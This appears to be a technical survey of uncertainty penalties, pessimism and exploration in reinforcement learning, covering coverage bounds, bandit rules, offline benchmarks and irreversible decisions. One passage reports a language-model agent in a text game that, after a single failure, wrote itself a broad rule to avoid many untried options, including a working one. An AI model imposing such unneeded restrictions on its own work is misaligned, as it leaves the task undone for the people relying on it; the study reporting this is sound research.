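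For a task with $K$ steps, the corresponding bound compares the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ with any other policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \;\le\; 2\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[b_{K-t}(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

The average on the right is over the states and actions that $\pi$ would reach, so gaps in the data elsewhere don't affect the bound. If a good doctor's policy takes ten steps and $b$ is never above 0.1 along the way, the learned policy is worth at most 2 less than the doctor's. Jin and colleagues assume only that the data come from the environment in which the agent will act, not that they cover any particular part of it. The people or programs that collected the data may even have changed their methods as they went.

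A standard measure of coverage is the largest ratio between how often a policy meets a situation and takes a given action there, and how often that combination appears in the data. If a policy spends 20% of its time on something that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is at least 20. Jiang and Xie give bounds for choosing a policy with and without pessimism, and in both the worst loss grows with

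$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of records. Without pessimism, $C$ is the highest ratio for any policy the agent might consider, a requirement known as all-policy coverage. With pessimism it is the ratio for the one policy in the comparison, which is single-policy coverage. In either case, keeping the same bound with twice the ratio takes twice as much data.

The difference can be very large. Suppose a task has 20 yes-or-no decisions, and every sequence of answers leads to a different state. There are 1,048,576 sequences, and the all-policy ratio is at least that large for any dataset. But if half the records follow one good sequence, the ratio for that sequence is at most 2.

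This guarantee is relative to what the records cover. If they cover only mediocre treatments, the learned policy is guaranteed to do about as well as the best of those. If they don't cover a policy, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee relative to that policy. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of results since 2018, Steier (2025) concludes that consistent improvement is impossible in that case without further assumptions.

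### Optimists with the same worst case

Jin and colleagues also proved that pessimism is minimax optimal for a class of problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Its worst-case loss is as low as any method's, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. But Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that, for a simple choice among arms, minimax optimality is no reason to prefer pessimism.

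They considered rules that score each arm by its observed average plus an adjustment,

$$\hat{\mu}_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times arm $i$ appears in the data. The rule is pessimistic if $\alpha$ is negative, optimistic if it is positive and greedy if it is zero. For every $\alpha$ within the usual confidence range, the worst-case loss is as low as any rule can achieve, up to a logarithmic factor. The least-tried arm might be the best one, which a pessimistic rule would miss, or a bad one, which an optimistic rule would choose. In the worst case these mistakes are about equally costly.

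The rules behave very differently on particular datasets. Suppose some arms are good and the rest are bad, and the data contain many trials of some arms and hardly any of the others.

| Arms with many trials | Pessimistic rule picks | Optimistic rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| All the good ones, no bad ones | A good arm | A bad arm |
| All the bad ones, no good ones | A bad arm | A good arm |
| All of them | A good arm | A good arm |

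To do well, the pessimistic rule needs many trials of only one good arm, while the optimistic rule needs many trials of every arm worse than some good one, so that it can rule them out. The bound for the greedy rule is low only when the data include many trials of both a good arm and every arm worse than it, and in that case the other two rules also do well.

The pessimistic rule's requirement is easier to meet if chance decides which arms have many trials. With 10 arms, five of them chosen at random to have many trials, its bound is lower than the optimistic rule's at least 99.6% of the time, compared with only 50% for two arms. These figures compare bounds rather than actual losses, but simulations showed the same pattern. With two arms, each rule was better on half the problems. As the number of arms grew, the pessimistic rule became the best of the three rules on nearly all problems.

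Real datasets aren't random in this way. Doctors mostly prescribe treatments they think work, so pessimism should work even better on hospital records than on random data. But a file of failed experiments contains many examples of bad options and very few of good ones. A pessimistic agent trained on it would repeat the least bad of those failures.

Xiao and colleagues also proved that for any rule, there are problems on which another rule with a near-optimal worst case loses less, by a factor that can grow without limit as the dataset gets larger. To separate the rules, they divide each rule's loss by the difficulty of the problem, measured as the error in estimating the best arm's value when that arm is already known. On this criterion, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, while the greedy and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily badly.

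The criterion largely decides the result, because it counts some mistakes much more heavily than others. If the best arm has 10,000 trials, the typical error in its average is about 0.008, so a loss of 0.3 counts as roughly 38. If the best arm has only four trials, the typical error is about 0.4, and the same loss counts as 0.75. A pessimistic agent's characteristic mistake is to miss a good option that the data barely cover, and this criterion gives that mistake little weight. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a description of when pessimism helps, namely when the data are informative about the best option's value.

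A designer who cares only about the worst case must still choose between measuring reward and measuring regret, the amount lost compared with the better arm. If the known arm pays 0.5 on average and an untried arm's average could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the known arm has the higher guaranteed reward. But the two arms tie on worst-case regret, since either could turn out 0.5 worse than the other. Tossing a coin between them cuts the largest possible average regret to 0.25. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to show that maximising the lowest reward and minimising the highest regret, which are the same goal when values are known, can favour different choices under uncertainty.

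### From the theorems to neural networks

Good coverage isn't always enough, because the agent must also be able to represent the values it is estimating. More data doesn't reduce the errors that arise when it can't. Che's tutorial lists which combinations of assumptions let an agent learn from a reasonable amount of data. Covering one good policy is enough in the linear problems that Jin and colleagues studied, but not in problems where the agent can represent only that policy's values. Even covering every policy can fail if the data include situations that the agent could never reach. In Che's example, someone has put a cleaning robot on a shelf and recorded what happened. The robot can't tell that it will never get there by itself, so those records can distort its other estimates.

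For neural networks, the main difficulty is computing the bound in line 3 of the algorithm. Jiang and Xie note that reliable bounds for each state and action are hard to obtain outside simple linear cases. A common shortcut treats the network's last layer as a fixed set of features and applies the linear formula, but the guarantee then no longer holds. If the resulting $b$ is too small for even one action, the agent may choose that action because its value is overestimated.

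The agent can consider every value function that fits the data about as well as the best one, instead of using separate bounds. It rates each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, then picks the policy with the highest rating. This applies the maxmin rule to learning. The method also has the single-policy guarantee, but finding the lowest value is a hard optimisation problem with neural networks.

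Many practical methods instead penalise the agent for departing from the behaviour in the data. The penalty is usually the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of taking an action and that of the original policy, which produced the data. Jiang and Xie consider this a weak restraint. If the agent always takes an action that the original policy chose one time in 1,000, the penalty is only about 7 per step. After 20 steps the total is about 138, although the original policy would have produced that sequence once in $10^{60}$ attempts.

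Steier advises practitioners to estimate coverage before they try to improve a policy. Where coverage is poor, they should report a range for the policy's value and hold off deploying it until they have more data.

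## Experiments with and without an uncertainty penalty

The theory of pessimism bounds how much an agent can lose in the worst case, but it doesn't establish how an uncertainty penalty affects performance on ordinary tasks. Researchers can measure this effect by training the same agent with and without the penalty and comparing the rewards it earns. Few studies vary only the penalty, and their results depend heavily on the data the agent learned from.

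### How penalties became standard

The early offline methods had no penalty. They applied ordinary Q-learning to a fixed dataset. According to Ni and colleagues, this worked on small problems with good coverage but failed on problems with many variables. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it failed because Q-learning needs a value for the agent's next action, and that action may not be in the dataset. A neural network then has to extrapolate, and if its estimate is much too high, the error passes back to earlier steps.

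Two remedies from 2020 became standard. One of them, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the dataset during training and raises those of actions in it, so it needs no separate measurement of uncertainty.

The other remedy is for agents that practise in a learned model of their environment, usually an ensemble of neural networks that predict the next state and reward. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each simulated reward. It also limits its simulated episodes, called rollouts, to between one and five steps, because small prediction errors build up over longer ones. MOReL, a stricter method from the same year, ends a rollout with a large penalty as soon as the networks' predictions differ by more than a set threshold. On the usual benchmarks, MOPO did better than a similar method with short rollouts and no penalty.

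An uncertainty penalty was not always necessary for good results. Agents without one did well when trained on sets of Atari game records with 50 million steps or more. One group turned MOPO's penalty into a bonus and got strong results on data from a simulated robot that had moved at random, but worse results on other datasets.

Much of the later work made agents more cautious without testing whether they needed to be. Zhang and colleagues, for example, take the lower of two networks' values as the estimate for each action, then shift the actions used in training towards those with higher estimates. They report that this improved two existing methods. But both methods already kept the agent close to its data, so the experiment compares two levels of caution and doesn't test an agent without any. Steier notes that such caution may make the agent miss good options.

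### A neutral agent with two arms

Ni and colleagues measured that loss in their two-arm problem, with 100 pulls and data only on the arm that gives a reward half the time. They trained a Bayes-neutral agent on the range of reward rates that its ensemble predicted. The agent could remember its pulls, so it learned to try the new arm for a while and then stay with whichever arm gave more reward. An agent with a heavy uncertainty penalty never left the known arm.

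The neutral agent earned slightly less than the penalised agent when the new arm was worse than the known one, because it had used a few pulls to test the new arm. It earned much more than the penalised agent when the new arm was better.

The two outcomes are so unequal because the agent can abandon a bad arm after a few pulls. Suppose, for example, that it tries the new arm ten times before choosing. If that arm gives a reward only 10% of the time, the agent collects about one reward from those pulls instead of five and then goes back to the known arm, so it loses about four rewards. If the new arm gives a reward 90% of the time, the agent keeps it for all 100 pulls and collects about 90 rewards instead of 50.

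Ni and colleagues also prove that, for some datasets as lopsided as this one, the Bayes-neutral policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin. This advantage depends on the agent having enough pulls left to use what it learns, and it could disappear if the new arm were harmful enough.

### NEUBAY

To test the same idea on harder problems, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, a Bayes-neutral agent for simulated robots. It trains 100 models on the dataset. For each rollout, it picks a starting point from the data and one of the models at random, and uses that model throughout. The agent remembers the whole episode, so it can learn to infer from experience which model fits its surroundings and adapt.

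Without a penalty, the agent needs another defence against overestimated values, and NEUBAY uses long rollouts. If a rollout lasts $H$ steps, the agent estimates the value of its first action as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_j \;+\; \gamma^H\,\hat Q$$

where $\hat r_j$ are the simulated rewards and $\hat Q$ is the network's estimate of everything after the rollout ends. Most of the overestimation comes from $\hat Q$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\hat Q$ has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but less than 0.01 after 500. NEUBAY's rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps.

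The agent still uses its uncertainty, but to decide when to end a rollout. It stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, since their predictions are then probably unreliable. Ni and colleagues also tried a stricter cut-off, which ended rollouts once disagreement exceeded its 90th percentile in the dataset. This lowered the average score from 80.1 to 22.5 on 12 datasets of running, hopping and walking robots. The rollouts ended too early, which made the agent rely more on $\hat Q$, which was far too high and less reliable than the models' predictions.

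The full test covered 33 datasets in four groups. For each group, the table compares NEUBAY's average score with that of the best competing method that Ni and colleagues cite. For the last two groups, the comparison includes only methods that also learn a model. A score of 0 is roughly the performance of random actions, and 100 is roughly that of an expert.

| Group | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
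|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion: running, hopping and walking robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion: the same robots, with narrower data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit: handling a pen, a door and a hammer | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze: steering an ant-like robot through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Ni and colleagues call NEUBAY competitive with the leading conservative methods, which is fair for the first group. But its average is lower than the best conservative method's in all four groups, and less than half as high in the mazes. NEUBAY also set new best average scores on seven datasets, although only three improvements were statistically significant.

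The results depended on the quality and coverage of the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets from poor behaviour, five of the seven with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, and only three of the 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. A penalty therefore seems most useful when the data cover little beyond a fairly good way to do the task.

### Changing only the penalty

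NEUBAY differs from its rivals in many ways, so those scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Ni and colleagues therefore added a penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. With $\lambda$ at 1, the agent loses one unit of reward for an average amount of uncertainty. The last two rows leave out tasks on which the agent scored zero.

| Group | $\lambda=0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
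| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A small penalty made almost no difference in the first group, and a large one lowered the average in every group. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty badly hurt performance. Rewards in the mazes are sparse, so the penalties along the way may have outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

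Some gains were much larger than the averages. On data from a moderately skilled hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On data from a hopping robot that had moved at random, it raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2, a new best result, even though heavy penalties significantly worsened performance on six of eight low-quality datasets. The gains required different values of $\lambda$.

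This comparison somewhat favours the neutral agent, because Ni and colleagues had tuned its other settings without a penalty. They also followed the common practice of choosing settings by running the trained agents in the real task environment. A hospital learning a treatment policy from old records couldn't safely do that, so it would have to pick $\lambda$ without seeing the results. The table shows how much a bad choice can hurt performance.

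Removing the agent's memory, to test the value of adaptation, lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3 in the mazes and from 80.1 to 75.8 in the first group, but raised it slightly in the second, from 64.7 to 66.8. The ability to learn during the task is a large part of the case for a neutral agent, but it did not help consistently on these benchmarks.

### A penalty that matters less as data grow

Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, isolated the penalty's effect more closely. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives each prediction a standard deviation, which shrinks as nearby data accumulate. Guo fitted such models to an artificial task with four possible actions, using 30 to 170 records from that task and sometimes data from related tasks. In the process that generated the records, the fourth action was chosen only 3% of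 the time.

Guo derived two policies from each fitted model. One chose the action with the highest estimated value, and the other did the same after subtracting 0.75 standard deviations from each estimate. The table gives the average loss over 30 repetitions, compared with always choosing the best action. The losses without the penalty are the sum of the losses with it and Guo's figures for the gain from using it.

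| Records | Loss without penalty | Loss with penalty | Gain | Picks the rare action, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.053 | 49% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.105 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 43% | 23% |
| 80 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0.034 | 29% | 13% |
| 120 | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 12% | 3% |
| 170 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 2% | 0.1% |

The penalty helped at every dataset size, but the gain shrank from 0.053 to 0.004 because an agent with more data makes fewer mistakes to prevent. The gain shrank more slowly as a share of the loss. The penalty removed about 45% of the loss with 30 records and about 30% with 170.

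Guo designed the rare action to be worse than the other three, so avoiding it was usually right. If it had been the best action, the same penalty could have done harm.

The prior also probably made the unpenalised policy look worse. Guo's models start every estimate at zero, while the actions' baseline values are −0.22, −0.25, −0.28 and −0.45. An action with very little data keeps an estimate near zero, which is better than any action's actual value. That may be why, with 30 records, the unpenalised policy chose the rare action almost half the time. A prior mean of about −0.3 might have prevented many of those mistakes without a penalty, just as shrinkage reduces the optimizer's curse. The experiment shows that a penalty can make up for an overoptimistic prior, but not that it would improve on a good one.

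Both policies also came from the same cautious training, in which the agent subtracted 0.75 standard deviations from its estimates of the value of later steps. The gain in the table therefore reflects only the penalty's effect on the final choice of action.

### From bonus to penalty

Online agents are often optimistic instead. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm. The agent had to learn what to do from comparisons between pairs of its own attempts. When it planned a movement, it added a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, what would happen next, and the long-run value.

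Averaged over all of training, the agent succeeded 76.1% of the time, compared with 62.6% for a version without any of the optimistic parts. Some of that difference came from choosing more informative pairs of attempts to compare. With the bonuses alone, the agent succeeded 69.3% of the time.

Nabail and colleagues then tested whether the trained agent would do better if it became cautious, by reversing the sign of the bonus at test time so that the planner avoided uncertain movements. Success fell from 86.2% to 51.0% at pressing a coffee machine's button, from 77.7% to 30.8% at opening a drawer, and from 36.4% to 6.4% at a sweeping task. It fell only slightly at opening a tap, from 89.5% to 85.9%. The higher figures come from their standard test, which uses neither a bonus nor a penalty, so the falls aren't just due to losing a helpful bonus.

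The figures are noisy, with a standard error of 20 percentage points or more for the penalised agent on three of the four tasks. The penalty may also not be the only difference, because the standard test runs the learned policy, while the penalised agent seems to choose its movements with the planner.

Nabail and colleagues suspect that their measure of uncertainty, though useful for deciding what to explore, is a poor guide to danger. Its scale may also be a problem, because the agent adjusted the size of its bonuses automatically during learning, and a size that suits exploration may not suit caution. The NEUBAY results show that a penalty of the wrong size can be worse than no penalty.

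### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A penalised agent can also do well for reasons that have little to do with its estimates of reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on standard datasets after replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards with the sign reversed.

In one test, Li and colleagues used a one-legged robot that should hop forward as fast as it can without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and better than an agent trained to imitate it. In some cases they even beat agents trained on the true rewards. The agents trained on wrong rewards also stayed upright longer, although none of those rewards encouraged this. Li and colleagues found similar effects with several offline methods, including conservative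 Q-learning, on dozens of datasets.

The researchers attribute the result to both pessimism and how people collect data. Records of a robot usually stop when it falls, so the longest records show the best behaviour. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about whatever lies beyond the end of a record, so it prefers actions that keep it within the data for as long as possible. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

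Suppose a task lasts 1,000 steps and the agent assigns a reward of −1 to every step after a record ends. If all the recorded rewards are zero, falling at step 200 gives a total of −800 and staying upright to the end gives 0. If the wrong rewards are instead −0.5 for every step the agent stays up, falling at step 200 gives $-100 - 800 = -900$ and staying upright to the end gives −500. In both cases the agent learns to stay upright.

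Li and colleagues show the same thing in a small grid where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Records that touched the lava ended early, while the agent could stay at the key forever. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration learned to reach the key when trained on each of the three wrong rewards. An agent that imitated the records failed because copying a recorded action can still lead to a place that the records don't cover, whereas the pessimistic agent looked further ahead.

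Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent comes close to maximising the rewards it was given under the constraint that it stay within the data. If every policy that obeys the constraint is good, the agent does well whatever the rewards are. If the data contain only safe states, the agent is also likely to remain in safe states. But they warn that, because of this constraint, even correct rewards won't produce the intended behaviour if the data are biased against it.

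They also found that wide coverage raises the best performance an agent can reach with correct rewards, but gives an agent with incorrect rewards more ways to go wrong.

This makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. A penalised agent may score well because it handles uncertainty sensibly, or because the penalty keeps it close to records of competent behaviour. Li and colleagues recommend also training each agent on wrong rewards, to measure how much of its score comes from the data. Their explanation would also fit the NEUBAY results, where the neutral agent was weakest on narrow data from fairly good behaviour. On such data, staying close to the records is a secure option because it already works fairly well.

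### Hazards that the benchmarks leave out

Few of these tasks contain a hazard that nobody foresaw. In the NEUBAY experiments, the agent is given in advance the conditions that end an episode, so it doesn't have to discover that falling over is a failure. A simulated robot that falls loses only the rewards it would have earned in the rest of the episode, then starts again undamaged. In Guo's task, the worst the agent can do is choose an action with a somewhat lower value.

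The benchmarks also score agents by average reward, which can hide rare accidents. Ni and colleagues tested each NEUBAY result on 120 episodes, 20 for each of six training runs. If each episode had a one-in-500 chance of an accident, there would be a 79% chance of seeing none in the whole test.

An average can also hide uneven results. On one dataset from a walking robot, NEUBAY averaged 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23.0. The best earlier method, which uses a penalty, averaged 95.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A designer who could train and deploy only one agent might reasonably prefer the earlier method despite its lower average.

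Ni and colleagues suggest bringing the penalty back where safety matters most. That could be good advice, but their experiments can't confirm it because they measure how much the penalty reduces reward, not how many unforeseen accidents it prevents.

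## What an agent loses by avoiding the unknown

When an offline agent wrongly rejects an option, it loses the reward it would have received. An agent that learns while acting also loses the data that would have exposed the mistake. The fifth premise is that the harm an agent avoids outweighs the reward and the learning it gives up. For an agent that learns while acting, the lost learning can be the larger of the two losses.

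### Why underestimates last

An agent that overestimates an option will try it, get less than it expected, and lower its estimate, but an agent that underestimates an option will avoid it, so its estimate stays wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will stay off cold ones too.

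Suppose an option pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, while the alternative always pays 0. The option is therefore worth 0.2 more per trial. A learner who doesn't know this tries the option and drops it for good once its running total is negative. Let $r$ be the probability that this ever happens. The learner loses the first trial with probability 0.4 and drops the option at once. Otherwise its total is 1, and it drops the option only if the total later falls by one and then by one again, each with probability $r$:

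$$r = 0.4 + 0.6\,r^2$$

The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller applies because the total tends to rise. So two thirds of these learners abandon the better option, most of them after a single trial. At even odds the equation becomes $r = 0.5 + 0.5\,r^2$, whose only solution is 1, so every learner eventually abandons an option exactly as good as the alternative.

The opposite mistake, keeping a bad option, never lasts. If the option yields +1 with probability 0.4 instead, every learner drops it, after five trials on average and with a total loss of 1. A more patient learner could continue until its total reached −5. It would lose 5 on a bad option, but it would abandon the good one only 13% of the time. Over 1,000 trials, it would earn about 174 on average from the good option, compared with 67 for the hasty learner. The patient learner therefore loses 4 more if the option is bad and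 gains 107 more if it is good, so patience is worthwhile if there is more than about a 4% chance that the option is good.

Denrell and March describe the same trade-off. Learners that adapt slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory are more willing to try new and risky activities, but they also stick with bad ones for longer.

When an uncertainty penalty leads an agent to avoid an option, the agent collects no data about that option, so the penalty does not shrink.

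### Careful learners underestimate too

A learner can undervalue an option even under a less crude rule than dropping it after one bad result. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. Suppose the option's true value is 0. A learner whose first two results average +1 will, on average, finish with an overall average of about 1/6, while one that starts at −1 will finish at about −2/3. The good start is corrected more because more trials follow it. If single results have a standard deviation of 1, the final average is −0.14 across all learners, and 59% of them end up with a negative one.

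A Bayesian learner accounts for its sample size, and its estimates are right on average whatever rule it uses to stop sampling. But most such learners still end up with estimates that are too low. Denrell simulated learners whose prior correctly made good and bad options equally likely, using the same rule of ten more trials or one. When the noise in each result had the same variance as the prior, 53.4% ended with a negative estimate, and when the noise variance was five times as large, 57.7% did. The average is still right because the negative estimates rest on fewer trials and are therefore less extreme.

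Even an optimal learning policy can have this result. Denrell's earlier paper, *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), showed that an agent with no dislike of risk can come to prefer a sure payoff to an uncertain one with the same average, when good and bad surprises are equally likely. An optimal learner sometimes stops testing an option because it expects to lose more from further trials than it would gain.

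Learners can come to seek risk instead if the uncertain option usually yields slightly more than its average but occasionally loses a lot. Suppose it yields +1 in 99% of trials and −99 in the rest, for an average of 0. After 50 trials, about 60% of learners have never seen the loss and rate the option highly. Learning by trial and error can therefore make an agent too cautious about ordinary gambles and not cautious enough about rare disasters.

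### Ambiguity aversion and the certainty trap

An agent that dislikes ambiguity may never explore. Suppose a known arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and a new arm gives the same reward with probability 0.2 or 0.9, which the agent thinks equally likely. The new arm's average reward is 0.55, so a Bayes-neutral agent tries it. Under the smooth model with a square root for $\phi$, the new arm is worth only as much as a known 0.49 chance of the reward. An agent that considers only the next pull therefore chooses the known arm, learns nothing about the new one, and makes the same choice every time. If the new arm's probability is in fact 0.9, the agent loses an average of 0.4 per pull.

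Economists call a choice self-confirming when it looks best given the agent's beliefs and nothing the agent observes contradicts them. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, proved that the more an agent dislikes ambiguity, the more choices can be self-confirming. An agent that repeats an action learns what outcomes to expect from it, while the alternatives remain ambiguous and therefore unattractive.

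An agent that plans ahead has more reason to experiment, but Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* that ambiguity aversion still makes such an agent more likely to get stuck in what they call a certainty trap. If the agent learns only from its own payoffs, the actions that could teach it something are the ones whose payoffs are ambiguous, so penalizing ambiguity also discourages the agent from gathering information.

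### People and language models

Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students each choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. The students saw only the result of the button they chose. They picked the better button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier study of the same problem. Three students tried it only once, and two never tried it.

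Fujikawa concludes that the hot stove effect is stronger than earlier work suggested. However, the experiment had no group that also saw what the other button would have paid, so an ordinary dislike of risk could explain some of the result. Fetchenhauer and Dunning included such a comparison in an experiment on trust, published in Psychological Science. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game with money. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, but less so if they got feedback on everyone, including the people they had decided not to trust.

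Agents built on language models sometimes generalise from one failure in a similar way. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 20 new text games whose rules they had to discover by playing. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent rewrote its own instructions between attempts. After a single combination failed, it added a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. Across the games, human players set a new personal best immediately after a lower-scoring attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. These players were the three with the highest peak scores in each game, out of 21 to 30, so the comparison favours the humans. Their more varied play also had a drawback. In the paper's main comparison of models, the top human in each game reached a higher peak than Claude Opus 5.5 (84.3 against 80.1, averaged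 over the games) but had a lower average over all attempts (53.5 against 61.0).

### Optimism and upper confidence bounds

The standard remedy in online learning is an optimistic bonus for uncertainty. Under the upper confidence bound rule, the agent scores each arm by the highest average that its data make plausible, and pulls the arm with the highest score. For rewards between 0 and 1, a common version of the score is

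$$\hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_i}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the arm's observed average, $N_i$ the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $t$ the number of pulls of all arms so far.

Suppose that after 1,000 pulls the agent has tried arm A 900 times, with an average of 0.5, and arm B 100 times, with an average of 0.3. With their bonuses added, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.67, so the agent goes back to B. If B keeps averaging 0.3, its bonus shrinks, and after about 30 more pulls the agent returns to A. If B's low average was bad luck, the agent finds that out. The bonus of a neglected arm also grows slowly as $t$ rises, so the agent never drops an arm for good and eventually corrects any underestimate.

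This testing loses the agent little reward in the long run. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer proved in 2002 that the agent's expected regret after $T$ pulls is at most about $8 \ln T / \Delta$ when there are two arms whose true averages differ by $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 0.2, the bound is about 370 after 10,000 pulls and 550 after a million.

The proof works by bounding how often the agent pulls the worse arm, and each of those pulls reduces the reward by only 0.2 on average. But suppose each one also had a one-in-500 chance of destroying the agent. An agent that pulled the worse arm 1,000 times would then have about a 14% chance of surviving. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with guarantees of this kind assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially work by trying everything.

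The assumption takes several forms. For a choice among arms, expected rewards only need to be bounded above and below. In tasks with many steps, theorists usually assume either that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can reach any state from any other. Zhu and colleagues' optimistic explorer relied on both.

### When trying everything is ruinous

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, dropped the assumption and asked what an agent could still learn. Their agent has a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each round it sees a new situation and either follows the policy (commits) or abstains, which always gives a reward of 0 and no information. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be negative without limit. The agent knows how far each situation is from familiar ones, and that the reward for committing changes only gradually with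 this distance.

An example from their simulations shows why the agent can't start by simply trying things. Suppose committing at a distance $|x|$ from the familiar has a payoff of $1 - |x|$, and $x$ follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which extreme values are fairly common. Half of all situations lie within a distance of 1, where the payoff is positive. But the rare, very distant ones bring such large losses that committing in the first round regardless of the situation has an infinite average loss, which no later success can offset.

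Caution can't solve every such problem either. If all $T$ situations lie at a distance of $T$, committing might gain 1 every time or lose about $T$ on the first attempt. An agent that never commits may miss out on a total gain of $T$, and an agent that commits once may lose about $T$. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks towards zero in this case.

Their own algorithm always abstains beyond a boundary at distance $\ln T$. Inside the boundary, it divides situations into small groups and commits in each group until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful, meaning that the highest plausible average for the group is below zero. Inside the boundary it is therefore as optimistic as the upper confidence bound rule. The boundary is wider when the agent has more rounds, because a longer future can make up for a larger loss.

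In simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, an upper confidence bound algorithm did well when distant situations were very rare. With Cauchy distances and the reward $1 - |x|$, it did disastrously, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. But an agent that commits only within a boundary loses reward when the policy in fact works everywhere. With Cauchy distances, about 5% of situations lie beyond the boundary, so over 500,000 rounds the agent gives up about 24,000 in reward and never learns that the policy works there.

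The cautious algorithm depends on having a safe option. Liaw and Plaut describe a "Heaven or Hell problem" in which an agent must take one of two actions, one with unlimited benefits and the other with unlimited harm, and can only guess which is which.

### Waiting for news

An agent can often postpone an irreversible action instead of refusing it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that being able to postpone has a value of its own. They were considering decisions such as whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore.

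Suppose an agent can build a dam this year or next. Building now brings a benefit of 1 this year. Over all later years, the dam will be worth 5 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, depending on how much the flooded valley matters. Building now is therefore worth 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 on average. If the agent waits, it forgoes the 1, but a survey of the valley will be ready by next year. The agent can then build if the survey shows that the dam will be worth 5, and otherwise leave the valley alone. Waiting is therefore worth $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ on average, so the agent should wait, although building now has a positive expected value.

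The agent in this example is Bayes-neutral. It waits because it expects to learn something and could not undo the dam once it was built. Changing either condition changes the decision, as the table shows.

| | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dam is permanent, survey arrives | 2.4 | 3 |
| Dam is permanent, no survey | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Agent can remove the dam at no cost, survey arrives | 4 | 3 |

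Waiting is worth 1.6 more with the survey than without it, and this difference is the value of keeping the choice open. The agent waits because 1.6 is more than the 1 it gives up by waiting. An agent that compared building now only with never building would leave out this value and build too early.

An uncertainty penalty is a poor substitute for this calculation. The dam's later value has a standard deviation of about 4.4, so an agent that subtracts $\lambda$ times this amount refuses to build whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.54. It refuses even in the second row, where no survey is coming and waiting gains nothing. It also refuses in the third row if it computes the penalty without considering that it could remove the dam.

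Waiting is also useless if the agent can learn the dam's effects only by building it, or if the site will go to someone else next year. In the first case, a small, reversible trial may be worth more than either building or waiting.

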